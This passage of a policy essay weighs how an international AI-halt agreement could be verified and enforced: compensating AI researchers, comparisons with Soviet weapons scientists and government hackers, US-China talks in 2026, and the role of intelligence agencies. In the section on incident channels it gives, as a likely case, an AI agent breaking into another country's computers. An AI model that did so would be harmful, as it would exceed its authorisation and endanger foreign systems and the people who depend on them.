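The proposal closest to paying researchers is a reward for whistleblowing. Scher points to the US program that gives people who report securities fraud 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Intelligence agencies would gain valuable sources this way, and would lose the legal cover for them if the agreement ended. But the host country's security service might see little difference between protecting a whistleblower and recruiting a spy. According to the draft's commentary, cash rewards might look like paying people to defect.

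### AI researchers and Soviet weapons scientists

Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors named in reports on six leading models, three of them Chinese, to estimate how many AI researchers matter. Allowing for companies that don't publish such lists, they put the technical staff of the top AI companies at roughly 5,000. A few hundred people may be critical. The head of one Amazon laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. A much broader group, about 70,000 people, attends the main AI conferences.

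| | Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s | AI researchers under an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 30,000 to 75,000 senior scientists | About 5,000 at top companies, with tens of thousands more who have relevant skills |
| Employer | State institutes, many in closed cities | Mostly private companies, with some universities and governments |
| Pay | Often under $100 a month, sometimes months late | High, and often partly in company shares |
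| Lawful alternatives | Few, often outside science | Permitted AI applications, existing products and ordinary software work |
| Main danger | Selling knowledge abroad | Secret work at home, or for another government |

By a rough calculation, compensating AI researchers would cost far more than supporting Soviet weapons experts did. Assume that a researcher at a leading company earns $500,000 a year and could earn $300,000 in permitted work, though the most sought-after people earn far more. Replacing the full pay of 5,000 researchers would then cost $2.5 billion a year. In under six months, that would exceed the total of about $1.2 billion that four American programs for Soviet weapons experts had cost by 2008. Covering only the $200,000 difference in pay would cost $1 billion a year. Paying the same 5,000 people at the rate of a typical ISTC grant, $2,100 for 100 days of work, would cost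 $10.5 million.

Two large governments could afford $1 billion a year, even for the decades that the halt might last. The better objection is that the spending might be unnecessary. Much of a researcher's high pay comes from competition between companies, and a working ban would end the bidding for forbidden skills. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would by itself cut the effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Most AI researchers would also have other good jobs, unlike the Soviet scientists, who needed grants because their lawful work no longer supported them.

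Foreign grants would also do little to stop researchers from joining a secret project run by their own government, which could pay them, appeal to their patriotism or order them to take part. An AI agreement would have to prevent this, whereas the ISTC needed only to keep knowledge inside Russia. An American program that paid Chinese researchers would look like recruitment.

Tracking people may not work for long either. Researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two well-known models on fewer than eight H100-equivalents, according to work that Scher cites. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small, so the scarcity of human experts is very useful to monitors. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project will need only chips, since anyone can copy the systems. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate their research fully by 2028.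 If they are roughly right, a jobs program for researchers could still be starting up when secret projects no longer need them.

### Government hackers as the closer parallel

Government cyber operators have more in common with Soviet weapons scientists than commercial AI researchers do. The state employs them, keeps their work secret, and has taught them skills that foreign governments would buy. They also belong to an organization that could oppose a treaty from inside the government, while AI researchers would have to lobby from outside.

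However, an AI agreement would not ruin their employer. A service that stopped preparing attacks on data centers would still have military networks, terrorists and foreign spies to work against. Staff who left could probably find work in commercial security. Grants would therefore have less influence on them than they had on the Soviet scientists.

Some civilian work suits these operators. Besides testing verification equipment, they could find and repair weaknesses in hospitals, power grids and other essential systems, and IFP wants the National Security Agency to put more effort into such defense. But the country needs that work with or without an agreement, and a government would have little reason to redirect its saboteurs as long as Article XII keeps sabotage available.

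### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* reported in September 2026 that China's minister of state security had published a warning that runaway AI systems could threaten the Communist Party's control. An American official told the newspaper that the warning matched private thinking in the Chinese government.

A security service that fears the technology itself may want limits on it even if they bring the service no budget or mission. But the fear could just as well lead the ministry to tighten control at home. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wanted a negotiated solution, particularly while it was behind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution concluded nearly the opposite, that China had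 become more willing to talk as it appeared to fall behind.

The Los Angeles Times reported that President Trump's advisers disagreed about whether to negotiate at all, and that senior officials doubted anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. If those doubts are sincere, they are a reason to do the monitoring that IFP recommends. People who oppose limits for other reasons can also cite them, as happened in the dispute over nuclear tests.

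VOA described how the incident channel agreed at the September summit might work. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. He suggested that technical staff at the existing AI safety institutes or at new regulators could run the channel. Likely cases include an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

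Such a channel depends on each country reporting honestly about itself. An intelligence agency might notice an incident that the other government had kept quiet about, but nobody has described checking for such incidents as part of the arrangement. Someone could also try to verify compliance with the presidents' November understanding on keeping humans in military decisions, but the public accounts of it included no way to do so.

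Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was given the most prominent new job for an intelligence official, leading the "Super Intelligence Force", but the force's tasks are competition and threat assessment. As of early December, no public announcement had given an American or Chinese intelligence agency the task of checking compliance with an AI agreement, and there was no agreed limit on AI development to check. A secret order could exist, and American agencies surely watch Chinese AI already. But IFP wrote in its 2026 report that no organization had a mandate even to ensure verification technology would be ready in time.

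Secure communication between officials is in the second stage of the draft agreement's six-stage plan, and negotiated limits are in the third. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

### The proposals and the four questions

Under the MIRI draft, an agency would gain a chip register, inspection reports and legal protection for monitoring, all of which would weaken or disappear if the treaty failed. IFP's plan would give it almost nothing that depended on the agreement. Neither proposal offers dependable funding. The MIRI draft funds the joint body from contributions by the Council's members and leaves each government to fund its own intelligence service.

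Nobody has tried either plan, so any claim that the agencies would behave differently is a prediction. They would probably spend more effort on chips and data centers, but they already have reasons to do that. It would be a more telling change if they were willing to give the joint body a finding that exposed a good source. The draft relies on agencies doing this but gives them little in return for any particular disclosure, because they receive the joint body's information whether or not they contribute.

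An agreement would almost certainly benefit from the work of intelligence agencies. Governments can't easily find undeclared computing without them, and the veto on inspections makes them even more important. But their involvement could lead the other country to declare less. This is more likely under the draft than under SALT, because the government that receives the register would also keep the right to attack the sites listed in it.

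Intelligence agencies would keep all of their old mission under either plan. IFP's joint organization would expand work against Chinese technology, and Article XII of the draft would preserve sabotage and give it legal protection. Researchers would have to give up more than the agencies under the draft, because they would have to abandon their old work completely. They would also be offered less than the ISTC offered Soviet scientists, who could continue their old work.
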